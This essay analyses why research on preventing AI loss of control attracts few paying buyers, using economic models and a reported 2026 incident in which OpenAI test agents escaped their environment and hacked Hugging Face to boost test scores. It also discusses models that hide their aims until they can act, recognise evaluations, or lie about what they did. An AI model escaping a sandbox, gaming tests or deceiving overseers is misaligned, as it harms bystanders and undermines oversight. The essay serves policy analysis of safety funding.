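# Why AI loss-of-control research has no paying market

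## Loss-of-control research and what would count as a market for it

Loss-of-control research is technical work that tries to prevent advanced AI systems from acting in ways no one can correct or stop, or to detect that danger in time. Developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models) do some of it, as do universities, nonprofit organisations and government institutes. According to one argument, no ordinary buyer will ever pay for it, because this kind of safety lacks the features that let people buy and sell other kinds. If so, the research depends on taxes, charity, or developers who spend against their commercial interest.

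### What the term covers

Loss of control here means that an AI system acts against the intentions of its operators, the people or firms that run it, and they cannot correct or stop it. Published definitions share this core but differ on whether regaining control must be difficult. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, defines the term as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with control extremely costly or impossible to regain. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), requires only that humans have lost the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and leaves open whether they could regain it.

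The economics depend a good deal on whether people can recover from a loss of control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) sorts scenarios by how severe they are and how hard it is to interrupt the harm. A "deviation" causes some damage and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage, and containing it is difficult and perhaps very expensive, but possible. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as harm can be, as in human extinction. The definition used here excludes deviations, because somebody stops them, but includes bounded cases for as long as the operators' efforts fail. The argument that no customer would remain to react is literally true only in the strict case, so it may cover less of the field than it seems to.

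A looser definition would make it too easy to show that a market exists. Stix and colleagues quote a US Senate bill that defines loss of control to include an AI system merely deviating from its operators' rules or working beyond its intended scope. By that standard, a shop's chatbot offering an unauthorised discount is a case of loss of control, and shops do pay to prevent that. A definition can also be too narrow. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that humans can lose control through enough disruption, without any AI gaining it. The definition above covers this case because it depends on what the operators can no longer do.

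Loss of control differs from two neighbouring problems, misuse and mistakes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, groups AI risks partly by who, if anyone, has bad intent. In misuse, the system obeys a person who instructs it to do harm, such as a hacker who has it attack a power company. In a mistake, the system causes harm that nothing it has learned would indicate. For example, an AI agent running a power grid has no information that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads it and causes a blackout. Most product faults are of this kind, and the operator can withdraw the product and repair it. Loss of control belongs mainly under misalignment, where a system "knowingly" acts against the developer's intent, in a very broad sense of knowing.

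The grouping has practical consequences. Shah and colleagues expect standard safety engineering, such as testing and staged release, to reduce mistakes drastically. For the most severe risks, they reject the usual practice of learning from accidents, because developers cannot wait for such an event before deciding how to prevent it. Real cases can belong to more than one group. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help it copy itself out of the developer's computers.

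### Safety that sells and safety that may not

Loss-of-control research includes interpretability, scalable oversight and AI control. Interpretability researchers examine a model's internal workings, partly to look for signs of aims that its answers conceal. Scalable oversight researchers use AI systems to help supervise other AI systems whose work is too complex for people to judge unaided. AI control researchers assume that training may have failed and the model may be misaligned, so they monitor it and limit its access, much as a security team would with an employee it had reason to distrust.

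Commercially rewarded safety work, by contrast, raises sales or cuts costs for the company that does it. Developers reduce "hallucinations", or fabricated answers, by having the model draw on documents from a database. Bengio and colleagues' list of documented failures includes a chatbot that cited a non-existent reduced fare for bereaved passengers. Developers also defend AI agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page to hijack an agent that reads it. They also train customer-service chatbots to avoid abuse and bad advice. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of competing travel agencies whose chatbots might give unqualified legal advice to someone asking about a cancellation.

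Tsoy's model shows why this last kind of safety finds buyers. Each agency's cost per unit of output is

*a* + *b* / *n*^β

where *n* is the effective amount of safety training data, *b* sets how much the remaining errors cost the firm, and β describes how quickly more data removes them. The term *a* covers everything that would remain with a perfectly trained model. More data means fewer accidents and a lower cost, so an agency will train the model further itself or pay the model's provider to do so. Tsoy applies this only to lower-impact errors and leaves catastrophic risks out. That restriction is reasonable, and it also marks where the market's footing gives way: the formula needs accidents frequent enough to measure, with costs that turn up in the firm's own accounts. Even within these limits, Tsoy finds that the provider may invest too little, because the agencies' fees do not fully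 compensate it for the value its safety work creates.

The two kinds of work overlap more than the examples suggest. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers, came out of research on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developer or user intends. It then made ChatGPT polite enough for a mass audience. Nielsen (2025) concludes in *ASI existential risk* that technical alignment work is largely "market-supplied safety", which developers fund because it makes their products acceptable. On this view, most of what the market neglects is outside the developers, in institutions that could stop dangerous technologies from spreading.

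This is a real challenge to the claim that nobody pays, and the history behind it is accurate. But developers paying for a method that makes today's products agreeable doesn't show whether they would pay for the further work needed to restrain a system that conceals what it is doing. The useful test for any project is how much of it would continue if it no longer benefited the product.

### Who might pay

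A paying market consists of buyers who pay for the work because the benefit to them exceeds the price, without subsidy, gift or legal compulsion. There are six candidates for the role of payer:

- **Customers**, who might pay more for a model that stays under control, or buy monitoring tools for the models they already use.
- **The developer itself**, which might expect the work to protect its revenue, its staff's loyalty or its founders' lives.
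- **Investors**, who might make such work a condition of their money.
- **Insurers**, who might fund it to reduce future claims.
- **Governments**, through grants, contracts and their own research institutes.
- **Donors**, both individuals and foundations.

Insurers are a more plausible market for loss-of-control research than they first appear. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that fire insurers encouraged safer building materials, and that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in the United States pushed carmakers to adopt automatic emergency braking.

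Governments and donors can fund research without being a market for it. A donor pays for a benefit that goes mostly to other people, and a government spends tax money on behalf of the public, so neither payment shows that a buyer expected to come out ahead. A government can also be an ordinary customer. A defence ministry is part of the market when it buys monitoring software because it wants its own AI agents to work, but not when it gives a research grant. Private spending is also harder to classify when the law compels it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers a law that would require AI firms to carry insurance and might in effect force them or their insurers into a joint venture on safety research. Such a law could fund a great deal of useful work, but the firms or insurers would be paying because of the law.

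So we can learn little from the amount of money in the field alone. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes substantial spending by developers, academic laboratories, nonprofit evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, and government bodies in the United States and Britain. Some of this is plainly public or charitable. The developers' share is harder to classify because a company may fund an interpretability team for commercial reasons or because of its leaders' convictions, and the budget line looks the same either way.

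### The argument in three premises

*Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay for readers who normally trust free markets, contains an earlier version of the argument that the particular weaknesses of markets make them poorly suited to handling the danger from smarter-than-human AI.

1. *No customer feedback.* The worst failures leave no customer to complain, sue or change supplier.
2. *No advance verification.* A buyer cannot check beforehand that the research will work when it is needed.
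3. *Losses borne by everyone.* Whoever pays to prevent the failure receives only a small part of the benefit.

Therefore nobody has a sufficient reason of their own to buy the research.

Car safety shows how feedback normally lets buyers change their minds. AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* recounts that Ford offered seat belts for an extra $9 in 1956 and gained no competitive edge from its safety campaign. A few years later, Volvo judged that buyers did care about safety and promoted the three-point belt. Drivers could change their minds because crashes happened one at a time and left survivors and witnesses.

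Loss-of-control research is what economists call a credence good, a product whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) traces the idea to Michael Darby and Edi Karni in 1973 and uses car repair as an example. The driver can tell that the car runs again, but not whether it needed the new part on the bill. The buyer of loss-of-control research may be worse off than the driver, because if no disaster follows, the buyer cannot tell whether the research prevented one or there was none to prevent.

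The claim about shared losses draws on two further ideas, externalities and public goods. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction that causes it. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010), written for the International Monetary Fund, gives a similar definition. When a late-night bar keeps the street awake, the owner and the drinkers have agreed on a price, but the neighbours lose sleep. A public good benefits people whether or not they pay, and one person's use does not diminish it for others. A street lamp lights the way for every passer-by, so each resident has a reason to let someone else buy it. An AI disaster would be an enormous externality, and research that prevents one would be a public good because it would protect people whether or not they had paid for it. Courts can make the responsible company cover some of the loss, but only up to what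 it can pay. Beyond that point the company is "judgment-proof", a term that an analysis in Lawfare applies to AI firms, and the victims bear the rest.

The conclusion depends on all three premises. A skydiver killed by a faulty parachute cannot switch brands, but parachutes still sell because makers can test them by dropping them and because the buyer's own life is at stake. Patients pay for treatments they cannot evaluate because they are the ones who are ill. If any of the premises is weak for a given piece of research, someone may be willing to buy it.

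### A strong claim and a weak one

"The market won't pay for this" can mean either that nobody will pay (the strong claim) or that buyers will pay far less than the work is worth to everyone it protects (the weak claim). A single real buyer refutes the strong claim but is little evidence against the weak one.

Much of the case for optimism applies only to the strong claim. *Why AI safety should be for profit* argues that lawsuits, fines, the need to keep staff and nervous investors are what move companies, and that AI safety could become a business as cybersecurity did once breaches grew expensive. *AI safety needs startups* treats revenue as a test of whether anyone wants the product, but it grants that nonprofits do critical work that is hard to support commercially, which is more or less the weak claim.

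Commercial demand can also change quickly. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* models companies as funding safety until another dollar would earn more elsewhere. It argues that their incentives to fund safety rose sharply after July 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped a security test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face (Cameron 2026, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*). Even so, the essay does not expect companies to fund the more ambitious alignment projects for commercial reasons. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* similarly argues that we should strongly suspect there is too little exploratory safety research, because it has large upfront costs and its results also benefit firms that did not pay for it.

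For someone with a particular project to judge, the difference is practical. Under the strong claim, looking for revenue is a waste of time. Under the weak claim, revenue may cover part of the work, most likely the part that also improves a product, and the danger is that the rest quietly falls away. The questions to ask of any piece of research, in order, are these:

1. Does it address loss of control, or does it address misuse or an ordinary product fault? If it does several of these things, which part would someone buy for the product benefit alone?
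2. If the research failed, would customers see the failure, survive it and be able to take their business elsewhere?
3. Could a buyer check, before paying, that the research does what its makers claim?
4. How much of the loss that it might prevent would otherwise fall on the party paying for it?
5. If customers have no reason to pay, does anyone else have a reason of their own: founders who fear for their lives, investors, insurers, or a developer that wants to impress recruits and governments?
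6. Would the money from all these buyers cover the work on the scale the risk calls for, or only a saleable fraction of it?

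## Whether customers can learn from the failure

### How buyers make sellers careful

Markets normally reward safety because customers learn from failures. When a product harms someone's health or loses them money, other buyers hear about it and work out which company made the product. Some of them buy elsewhere or insist on a lower price, and the company loses more than prevention would have cost. The company and its rivals then spend more on preventing the next fault. This can happen even if nobody cares about safety in general, because the buyers are protecting themselves and the managers are protecting sales.

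Market incentives to make products safe depend on certain conditions, which *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) summarised from the economics of product safety. Buyers need accurate information about how safe a product is, either before its release or from the harm it does afterwards. The company needs the same information, and it must expect to deal with its customers for long enough that its reputation matters. Askell and colleagues, then at OpenAI, judged these incentives weaker for AI companies than for most others, because few buyers can assess a complex model and a company may gain more from being first than from being careful.

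Customers can learn from harm, rather than from inspecting a product, only if some of them survive, the harm happens repeatedly, people find out about it, and someone can trace it to the product. Faulty car brakes meet all four conditions. As in the seat-belt case, crashes leave survivors who can buy another make, and they are common enough to count. Police, insurers and newspapers record them, and an engineer can usually tell whether the brakes failed and who made them.

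Loss of control can violate every one of these conditions. In the strict kind, such as human extinction, there are no survivors and no second event from which to estimate a rate. Much milder cases can also go unseen, because a system that works against its operators may conceal what it is doing, and operators who notice may prefer to keep quiet. The failure is also harder to attribute than a brake failure, because an AI agent can act through other people's accounts and computers, and its victim may know only that there was an intruder.

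### Failures that end one company

Some failures are more serious than a faulty chatbot but ruin only a single company. Suppose a developer's AI system destroys its customers' records, and the lawsuits and cancellations put the developer out of business. The developer can no longer apply the lesson, but its rivals' customers are alarmed and still buying, and they can ask their own suppliers what would prevent the same thing from happening to them. A market needs surviving buyers somewhere in the industry, but they don't have to be customers of the company that failed.

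Most customers would likewise survive a "bounded" loss of control and could react to it.

Customers might still learn little they could act on. Rival developers would have a strong incentive to blame the failed company's carelessness rather than a weakness they share. If they all trained their models in much the same way, a frightened customer would have no safer supplier to choose and could only use less AI. The next failure might also come from a more capable system before anyone had acted on the first.

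### What a clean record proves

Customers also draw conclusions when nothing goes wrong. Suppose a firm uses an AI agent 1,000 times without a failure. If each use carries the same independent probability *p* of failure, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)^1000. The largest *p* that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − *p*)^1000 = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.003.

After 1,000 uses without a failure, the firm can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of failure-free uses, so getting it below one in a million takes about 3 million of them. Such a limit is useful evidence about a chatbot that might misquote a fare.

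The calculation assumes that future uses will resemble past ones. That assumption can fail if a system behaves well only until it has an opportunity to misbehave successfully. If none of the 1,000 uses gave it that opportunity, the firm has never observed how it behaves in that situation, and the upper limit on the probability of betrayal there is still 100%.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief on new evidence, gives the same result. Suppose the firm starts with a 5% suspicion that its agent is of this patient kind. A sound agent and a patient one would both produce 1,000 clean uses, or a million, so seeing them leaves the suspicion at 5%. Suppose instead that the firm has a 5% suspicion of a clumsy fault that shows up in 1% of uses. An agent with that fault would have only about a 4 in 100,000 chance of producing 1,000 clean uses, so seeing them would reduce the suspicion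 to about 2 in a million.

A perfectly patient system is an idealisation. A real one might misjudge its chances and fail visibly, and customers could learn from that. Researchers might also catch such systems carrying out deceptive plans in laboratory tests, if the systems did not recognise the tests, and this could worry customers before any of them were harmed. But even imperfect patience can make the danger harder to see, because the better a system is at judging when it would succeed, the less its ordinary behaviour reveals. This judgement is likely to improve as systems become more capable.

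### The case that customers shape AI behaviour

Optimists point out that companies mostly give customers what they want, and that those that don't tend to lose to companies that do. Customers and regulators have already influenced how commercial models such as GPT-4 behave. On this view, AI systems will improve gradually, rather than becoming "general AI" on a particular day after which markets stop working. Buyers will press for what they want at every step, and developers' private values will matter comparatively little. A related argument is that very large technology companies will try hard to make AI systems follow instructions, because a system that doesn't is a bad product.

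These arguments have merit, but the one about values assumes that someone has solved the technical problem of alignment. It predicts which aims developers will give their systems once they can, but not who will pay for the research that would make this possible. The related argument about obedience faces a different objection. Customers may be content to pay for a misaligned system that only appears aligned, as long as it seems to do good work, satisfies the board and passes every audit that people can follow.

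Events in 2025 fit both accounts. OpenAI quickly withdrew an update to its chat model GPT-4o after users complained that it flattered them, as optimists would expect. At about the same time, many people moved to newer models that were more capable but sometimes lied about what they had done, including some safety researchers who disapproved of the lying. Customers evidently do influence faults that they notice, but they often accept those faults to get a more capable model.

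The most exact version of the optimists' case is the October 2026 market model by Tsoy, in which one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms. The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each firm then negotiates its fee, decides whether to add safety training of its own, and competes with the others for sales. A travel agency whose chatbot makes fewer costly errors can take business from other agencies, so each firm does more safety training than it would if the firms were maximising their joint profit. Competition between the provider's customers therefore raises spending on safety in this model, contrary to the usual fear that racing lowers it.

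The amount of safety data that each firm adds is

*k* = max(0, *T* − *s*), with *T* = (β*bA*/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

Here *T* is the total safety data the firm wants and *s* is the useful contribution of the provider's own training. As before, *b* sets the cost of the remaining errors and β is the speed at which data removes them. *A* measures how strongly the firm's profit responds to its costs, and λ is the price of a unit of data. If β is 1, *T* is the square root of *bA*/λ, so if errors cost four times as much, the firm wants twice as much safety data. If errors cost the firm nothing, *b* is zero and the firm adds no data.

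These results hold only for lower-impact errors, the only kind Tsoy's model covers. The number of accidents grows in proportion to the text the AI handles, and more data reduces it smoothly. Accidents damage the firm's reputation or lead to a fine, but Tsoy assumes that this penalty is not severe, so buyers in the model always survive their accidents. With loss of control, *b* might be zero in the firm's accounts every year until the event, then exceed what the company is worth. No firm could estimate it from experience, and more ordinary data would not necessarily reduce it.

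Two further assumptions limit how far the model applies to developers. The main version has a single provider, so firms cannot switch to a safer competitor. The provider also bears no direct cost when its model causes an accident, and gains from safety only through the higher fees firms will pay. Tsoy finds similar results when the provider is liable. The model therefore gives a sound reason to expect travel agencies to pay for better-behaved chatbots, but no reason to expect anyone to pay for restraining a system that conceals its aims.

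### The Hugging Face incident as a test

In July 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability, agents running on OpenAI models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for material that would raise their test scores. The incident offers a rare chance to see how customers respond to something close to loss of control.

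Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. The main intrusion began around 10 July, and on 16 July Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack by an autonomous AI agent system, without identifying its source. Hugging Face had already gone to the police by then, according to Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026). According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an alert on 19 July led OpenAI's security staff to the agents' activity. They connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

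This was at most a brief loss of control by the definition used here. The agents acted against OpenAI's intentions for days, but OpenAI began stopping the test runs once its staff understood what was happening. It was a warning shot (a visible but recoverable failure that shows a larger one is possible), and OpenAI also used that term. The companies had disclosed little damage by late July. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* that the intruder had reached several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets.

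Everyone survived, but it was less certain that customers would see the failure and learn who was responsible. For five days the public knew there had been an attack but not whose agents had carried it out, and OpenAI had no legal duty to say. Booth explains that state laws in California and New York require disclosure only when an incident could kill or seriously hurt more than 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion. Investigators might have traced the agents to OpenAI anyway, but customers found out after five days because the company chose to tell them.

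Customers also learned of the earlier signs late, and could not have found them in OpenAI's public record in June. An OpenAI team had seen agents reach the internet without permission in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp what those observations meant. In September, Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reported that the agents had hijacked Hugging Face accounts and probed the site as early as May. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had "been happening for a while" inside the company.

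Fortune (2026) reported that outsiders, including security researchers and executives, wanted a full account. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for the agents' complete records and $100 million worth of computing, but OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July, according to Constantin (2026) in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, the same day that two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, released their own findings.

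Customers who know the facts could still reasonably disagree about the lesson. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, told Stokel-Walker that the agent had not "gone rogue" but had cheated at a task it was given. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was accurate because hacking another company was clearly outside what OpenAI wanted. A buyer who accepts Woodward's reading may conclude that OpenAI ran a careless test and see no reason to doubt the product.

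### What customers did next

OpenAI's revenue shows no sign that customers left in large numbers. According to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, it rose almost 50%, from $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $10 billion in the third, which began three weeks before the disclosure. Revenue at Anthropic, its closest competitor, reached nearly $17 billion in the third quarter. The two companies count revenue differently, so their totals are not directly comparable, but Anthropic's growth rate was similar, at about 47%.

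Measures of business use mostly agree. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports a survey from August, the month after the incident, that asked companies which platform they mainly used to build AI agents. OpenAI came first, even though agents were what had gone wrong in the incident. Of the 162 companies that named a platform, 53 named OpenAI, 39 named Google and 18 named Anthropic.

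Spending moved towards OpenAI as well. 凤凰网's *AI价格战升温* (2026), a Chinese account of a Wall Street Journal story, gives figures for about 120,000 businesses that buy from OpenAI and Anthropic through the model marketplace OpenRouter. Anthropic's share of their combined spending fell from three quarters at the start of the year to about half in September. One chief executive who was moving work to OpenAI cited cost and a wish to depend less on any single developer. The same account mentions Claude users who were annoyed by the safety restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Restrictions on what users may ask are different from loss-of-control research, but the complaint shows that visible caution can reduce goodwill towards a developer.

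Payment data from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, are less favourable to OpenAI. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* found that OpenAI "underperformed" in July while the share of businesses paying Anthropic rose to 43.5%, but only the last third of that month followed the disclosure. Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) reports that 40.6% of businesses were paying OpenAI in October, the same as in September, and 44.8% were paying Anthropic. Kharazian also estimates that 1% of businesses supply 80% of the two developers' revenue, and that most of that 1% are venture-backed firms in technology, finance and technical services. These firms were unusually likely to have heard about the incident and to understand it.

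OpenAI's growth later stalled. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and roughly 20% below its internal target (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). Forlini reports that the new model's poor reception was at least partly to blame and describes strong competition, but does not list the July incident as a cause.

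The incident may still have hurt OpenAI's business, because other changes at the same time could have hidden the effect. OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 models in July, and the launch lifted revenue after a slow start to the year, according to a Financial Times report quoted by Willison, a software developer and blogger. AI developers were also cutting prices. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that the average price of a given amount of model use has fallen 41% since March. Lower prices attract customers but bring in less from each, so revenue and customer numbers can move in opposite directions.

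A moderate loss of revenue could easily go unnoticed in such figures. If the incident had cost OpenAI 5% of its third-quarter revenue, that revenue would otherwise have been about $10.5 billion, and growth would have been 57% instead of 49%. Nobody outside the company could tell whether this had happened. But the figures make it unlikely that customers left quickly and in large numbers, which might by itself have justified a big research budget.

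Customers also had sensible reasons to stay. OpenAI reported no effect on their data or service. The harm fell on Hugging Face and on a customer of another firm, which Reuters' *OpenAI’s rogue agent compromised a customer at a second tech firm* (2026) identified as Modal Labs. Most of the intrusion came from agents running on a research model that OpenAI never planned to sell, though some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it did sell. Worried buyers also had no obvious alternative. Booth notes that Anthropic had disclosed in April that one of its own models had gained unauthorised access during internal use.

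This suggests that customers punish a developer little or not at all for a near miss that harms someone else, which is what a warning shot will usually be. It is weaker evidence of what customers would do if an agent wrecked their own systems, which might well drive them away.

### Warning shots and the incentive to prevent them

OpenAI nevertheless changed its behaviour. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said it was imposing strict controls even though they would slow its research. It later delayed major training runs and promised more computing power for monitoring its models' written reasoning. If few customers left, something else must have prompted this. OpenAI had business reasons to act, since the agents had also gained administrator access to part of its own research systems. It was also facing public pressure and may have feared a worse incident.

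According to the equilibrium argument outlined earlier, which dates from September 2026, such changes happen because companies have become more aware of the risk. Companies can now spend more on safety before another dollar would earn more elsewhere. Work that seemed unprofitable in June, such as closer monitoring of agents during internal tests, may have a commercial sponsor by autumn.

Research funded by donors can therefore replace what a developer would have bought instead of adding to it. Suppose a developer would now buy 100 units of monitoring research for its own reasons, and a foundation supplies 30 equivalent units free. The developer can buy 70 and still have what it wanted, so the total stays at 100. In Tsoy's formula, firms likewise cut their own safety training as the provider does more. The foundation adds to the total only if it pays for more than the developer would buy,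 or for something the developer would not buy at all, such as the more ambitious alignment projects.

Visible failures alarm companies, governments and the public, who respond with more effort on safety, and that effort makes further failures rarer. As AI systems grow more capable and harder to align, effort has to rise to keep pace, and when it lags, more failures appear. Preventing small failures may therefore remove the warnings that would have prompted a larger response. In the worst case, the first failure anyone notices is unrecoverable. On this reasoning, some research that looks useful achieves little in the long run and may even do slight harm.

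The argument applies only until AI systems are able to take over. After that, an unprevented failure might be the last one, and strong controls become very important. The most serious difficulty with acting on the argument is that nobody knows when that point will come. A funder who holds back from preventing small failures is betting that they will stay small. These failures also harm bystanders such as Hugging Face, who have not agreed to serve as a warning. And an alarmed company may suppress the visible symptom, leaving the system no safer and its misbehavior harder to detect.

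The incident also suggests that small failures often give no one any warning. OpenAI staff saw agents misbehaving in late May, but the company's wider response came only after a break-in at another firm in July. Preventing the May episodes might have removed very little warning, because almost no one knew of them. The July break-in seems to have mattered because an outsider detected it and published it. Research that helps people detect failures and report them openly would produce more warnings, so the objection that prevention removes warnings does not apply to it. A developer has good commercial reasons to detect its own agents' misconduct early, but much less reason to pay for methods that would let everyone else see it.

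## Whether a buyer can check the work in advance

Buyers who cannot learn from a failure could still pay for loss-of-control research if they could check beforehand that it works. Parachutes sell on that basis. Honest sellers need the check as much as buyers do, because without it careful research sells for no more than a worthless imitation.

### How hidden quality empties a market

The standard account of this problem is *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), which uses the example of used cars. An owner learns over months of driving whether a car is good or a "lemon", but a buyer cannot tell, so good cars and lemons sell at the same price. That price reflects the average car, so it is too low for the owners of good ones, who keep them. The average quality then falls, buyers offer less, and the owners of fairly good cars stop selling too.

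Akerlof's model shows that this can go on until nobody trades. Suppose that quality, *x*, is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at *x* and a buyer values it at 1.5*x*, so every car is worth half as much again to the buyer. At a price *p*, only owners whose cars are worth less than *p* will sell. The average quality on offer is then *p*/2, and an average car is worth

1.5 × *p*/2 = 0.75*p*

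to a buyer. Whatever the price, buyers would be paying *p* for something worth three quarters of *p*, so they refuse. No car changes hands, although both sides would gain from selling every one of them.

Akerlof's buyers at least find out later what they bought. Economists classify goods partly by when buyers can judge their quality. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's *The Economics of Credence Goods* gives clothes as an example of a good people inspect before buying, and wine as one they judge by drinking it. Buyers of a credence good can't be sure of its quality even after using it.

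In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, Darby and Karni (1973) examined services such as repairs, where the same seller diagnoses the problem and sells the solution. Having one mechanic do both is cheaper, but the customer then depends on advice from someone who profits from it. According to Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, Darby and Karni argued that sellers in such markets persistently prescribe more than the customer needs. Later evidence from the Swiss canton of Ticino fits this argument. The general population there had a third more operations than doctors and their relatives, who were better able to judge whether they needed surgery.

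Competition between sellers doesn't solve this problem. Chiu and Karni model two rival repair shops and find no equilibrium without fraud, even though customers can refuse to pay if the repair fails.

### Why loss-of-control research is an extreme case

The buyer of loss-of-control research lacks even that protection, because a method for restraining a deceptive AI system may not get a real test until years after the buyer has paid for it. The buyer also has no equivalent of Ticino's doctors, a well-informed group whose own choices others can use to judge what is worth having. Experts disagree about which methods would work on systems more capable than today's, and none of them has been able to test a method on such a system.

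The researchers selling a method may not know whether it works either. The comparison with used cars is then less exact, because Akerlof's market fails when sellers know more than buyers. Akerlof notes that if both sides have the same estimate of each car's quality, they can trade at a price that reflects it. Buyers and sellers of research can likewise agree on a sale when neither knows whether the method works, and companies often buy research that may fail.

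When buyers cannot check the work in advance, the reward for doing it well is weaker. If two teams offer methods that look identical, but one has spent an extra year looking for faults in its own, the buyer cannot see the difference and will not pay for the extra year. Any commercial benefit from the extra care goes to the whole field, because the field's average quality rises slightly.

Darby and Karni's point about diagnosis also applies to AI developers, but with the incentive reversed. A mechanic earns money by fixing the faults he finds, so he has a reason to find too many. A developer that finds a fault in its own model must pay for the repair and perhaps delay a launch, so it has a reason to find too few. An outside firm that sells monitoring software has the same incentive as the mechanic.

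### How good a test has to be

Suppose a sound method for keeping AI agents under control is worth $100 million to a developer and costs $60 million to produce. An ineffective method looks the same but is worth nothing and costs very little. Half of the methods for sale are sound. A developer that cannot tell them apart will pay at most $50 million, which is less than a sound method costs to produce, so the teams producing sound methods leave the market. Only ineffective methods remain, and once the developer realises this, it will pay nothing.

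Now suppose that someone devises a test that every sound method passes and that catches a fraction *d* of the hollow ones. If *s* is the share of methods that are sound, the most that the developer should offer for a method that has passed is

$100m × *s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *d*)).

If the test catches 80% of hollow methods, 50 sound methods and 10 hollow ones pass out of every 100 tested. A method that passes has a 50 in 60 chance of being sound, so the offer rises to about $83 million, and teams with sound methods can make a profit. If the test catches only 20%, 40 hollow methods pass, the offer is about $56 million, and the market fails again.

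The market needs a test that catches only a third of the hollow methods, as long as half of those on offer are sound. As sound methods become rarer, the test has to be much better:

| Share of methods that are sound | Offer with no test | Offer if the test catches 20% | Offer if the test catches 80% | Catch rate needed for a $60m offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $50m | $56m | $83m | 33% |
| 25% | $25m | $29m | $63m | 78% |
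| 10% | $10m | $12m | $36m | 93% |

In a field where nobody yet knows what will work on future systems, 10% may not be unduly pessimistic.

A working market also attracts imitators. At a price of $83 million, an unsound method with a one in five chance of passing the test is profitable on average if it costs less than about $17 million to make. As such methods multiply, the share of sound methods falls. Once it drops below about 23%, a buyer can no longer justify offering $60 million, even for a method that passes the 80% test.

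The market can also fail because the test rejects sound methods. If the 80% test wrongly fails a quarter of them, the offer drops only slightly, to $79 million. But teams that have already spent $60 million get paid only three times in four. They receive $59 million on average, slightly less than they spent, so the market fails.

An experiment with real people gave broadly similar results. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) asked participants to do tasks such as spotting deceptive hotel reviews. Participants could hand each decision to one of ten AI systems, some of which were poor. Some participants could see each system's accuracy score but not the quality of its data. This partial information helped them avoid the poor systems, enough to offset a doubling in their number. It helped less when most systems were poor.

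Even participants with full information handed over only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right nine times in ten, and they lost around 20% compared with handing over everything. Buyers may therefore pay too little even for quality they can verify. The experiment also made quality easier to judge than it would be in a real market, because the experimenters supplied the scores. Erlei and colleagues point out that real suppliers have an incentive to publish favourable results and hide the others.

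### What a buyer could ask to see

A buyer could ask for evaluations, a written safety case, interpretability results or an outside audit. These can provide evidence about existing systems, but a buyer who wants protection from a more capable system needs to know how much of that evidence will still apply to it.

Evaluations test what a model can do or tends to do. A bad result is informative because a monitor that misses sabotage by a weak model is unlikely to catch a stronger one. A good result is most reassuring when it shows that a model lacks some dangerous ability, because the model's aims then matter much less, but the next model may have that ability. Tests of how a model tends to behave are also less reliable if the model recognises them, and recent models often do, according to Anthropic's figures as discussed by cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation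 awareness*. A buyer would want to know how much this recognition changes a model's behaviour, and cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that AI systems and their reasoning are also becoming harder to monitor.

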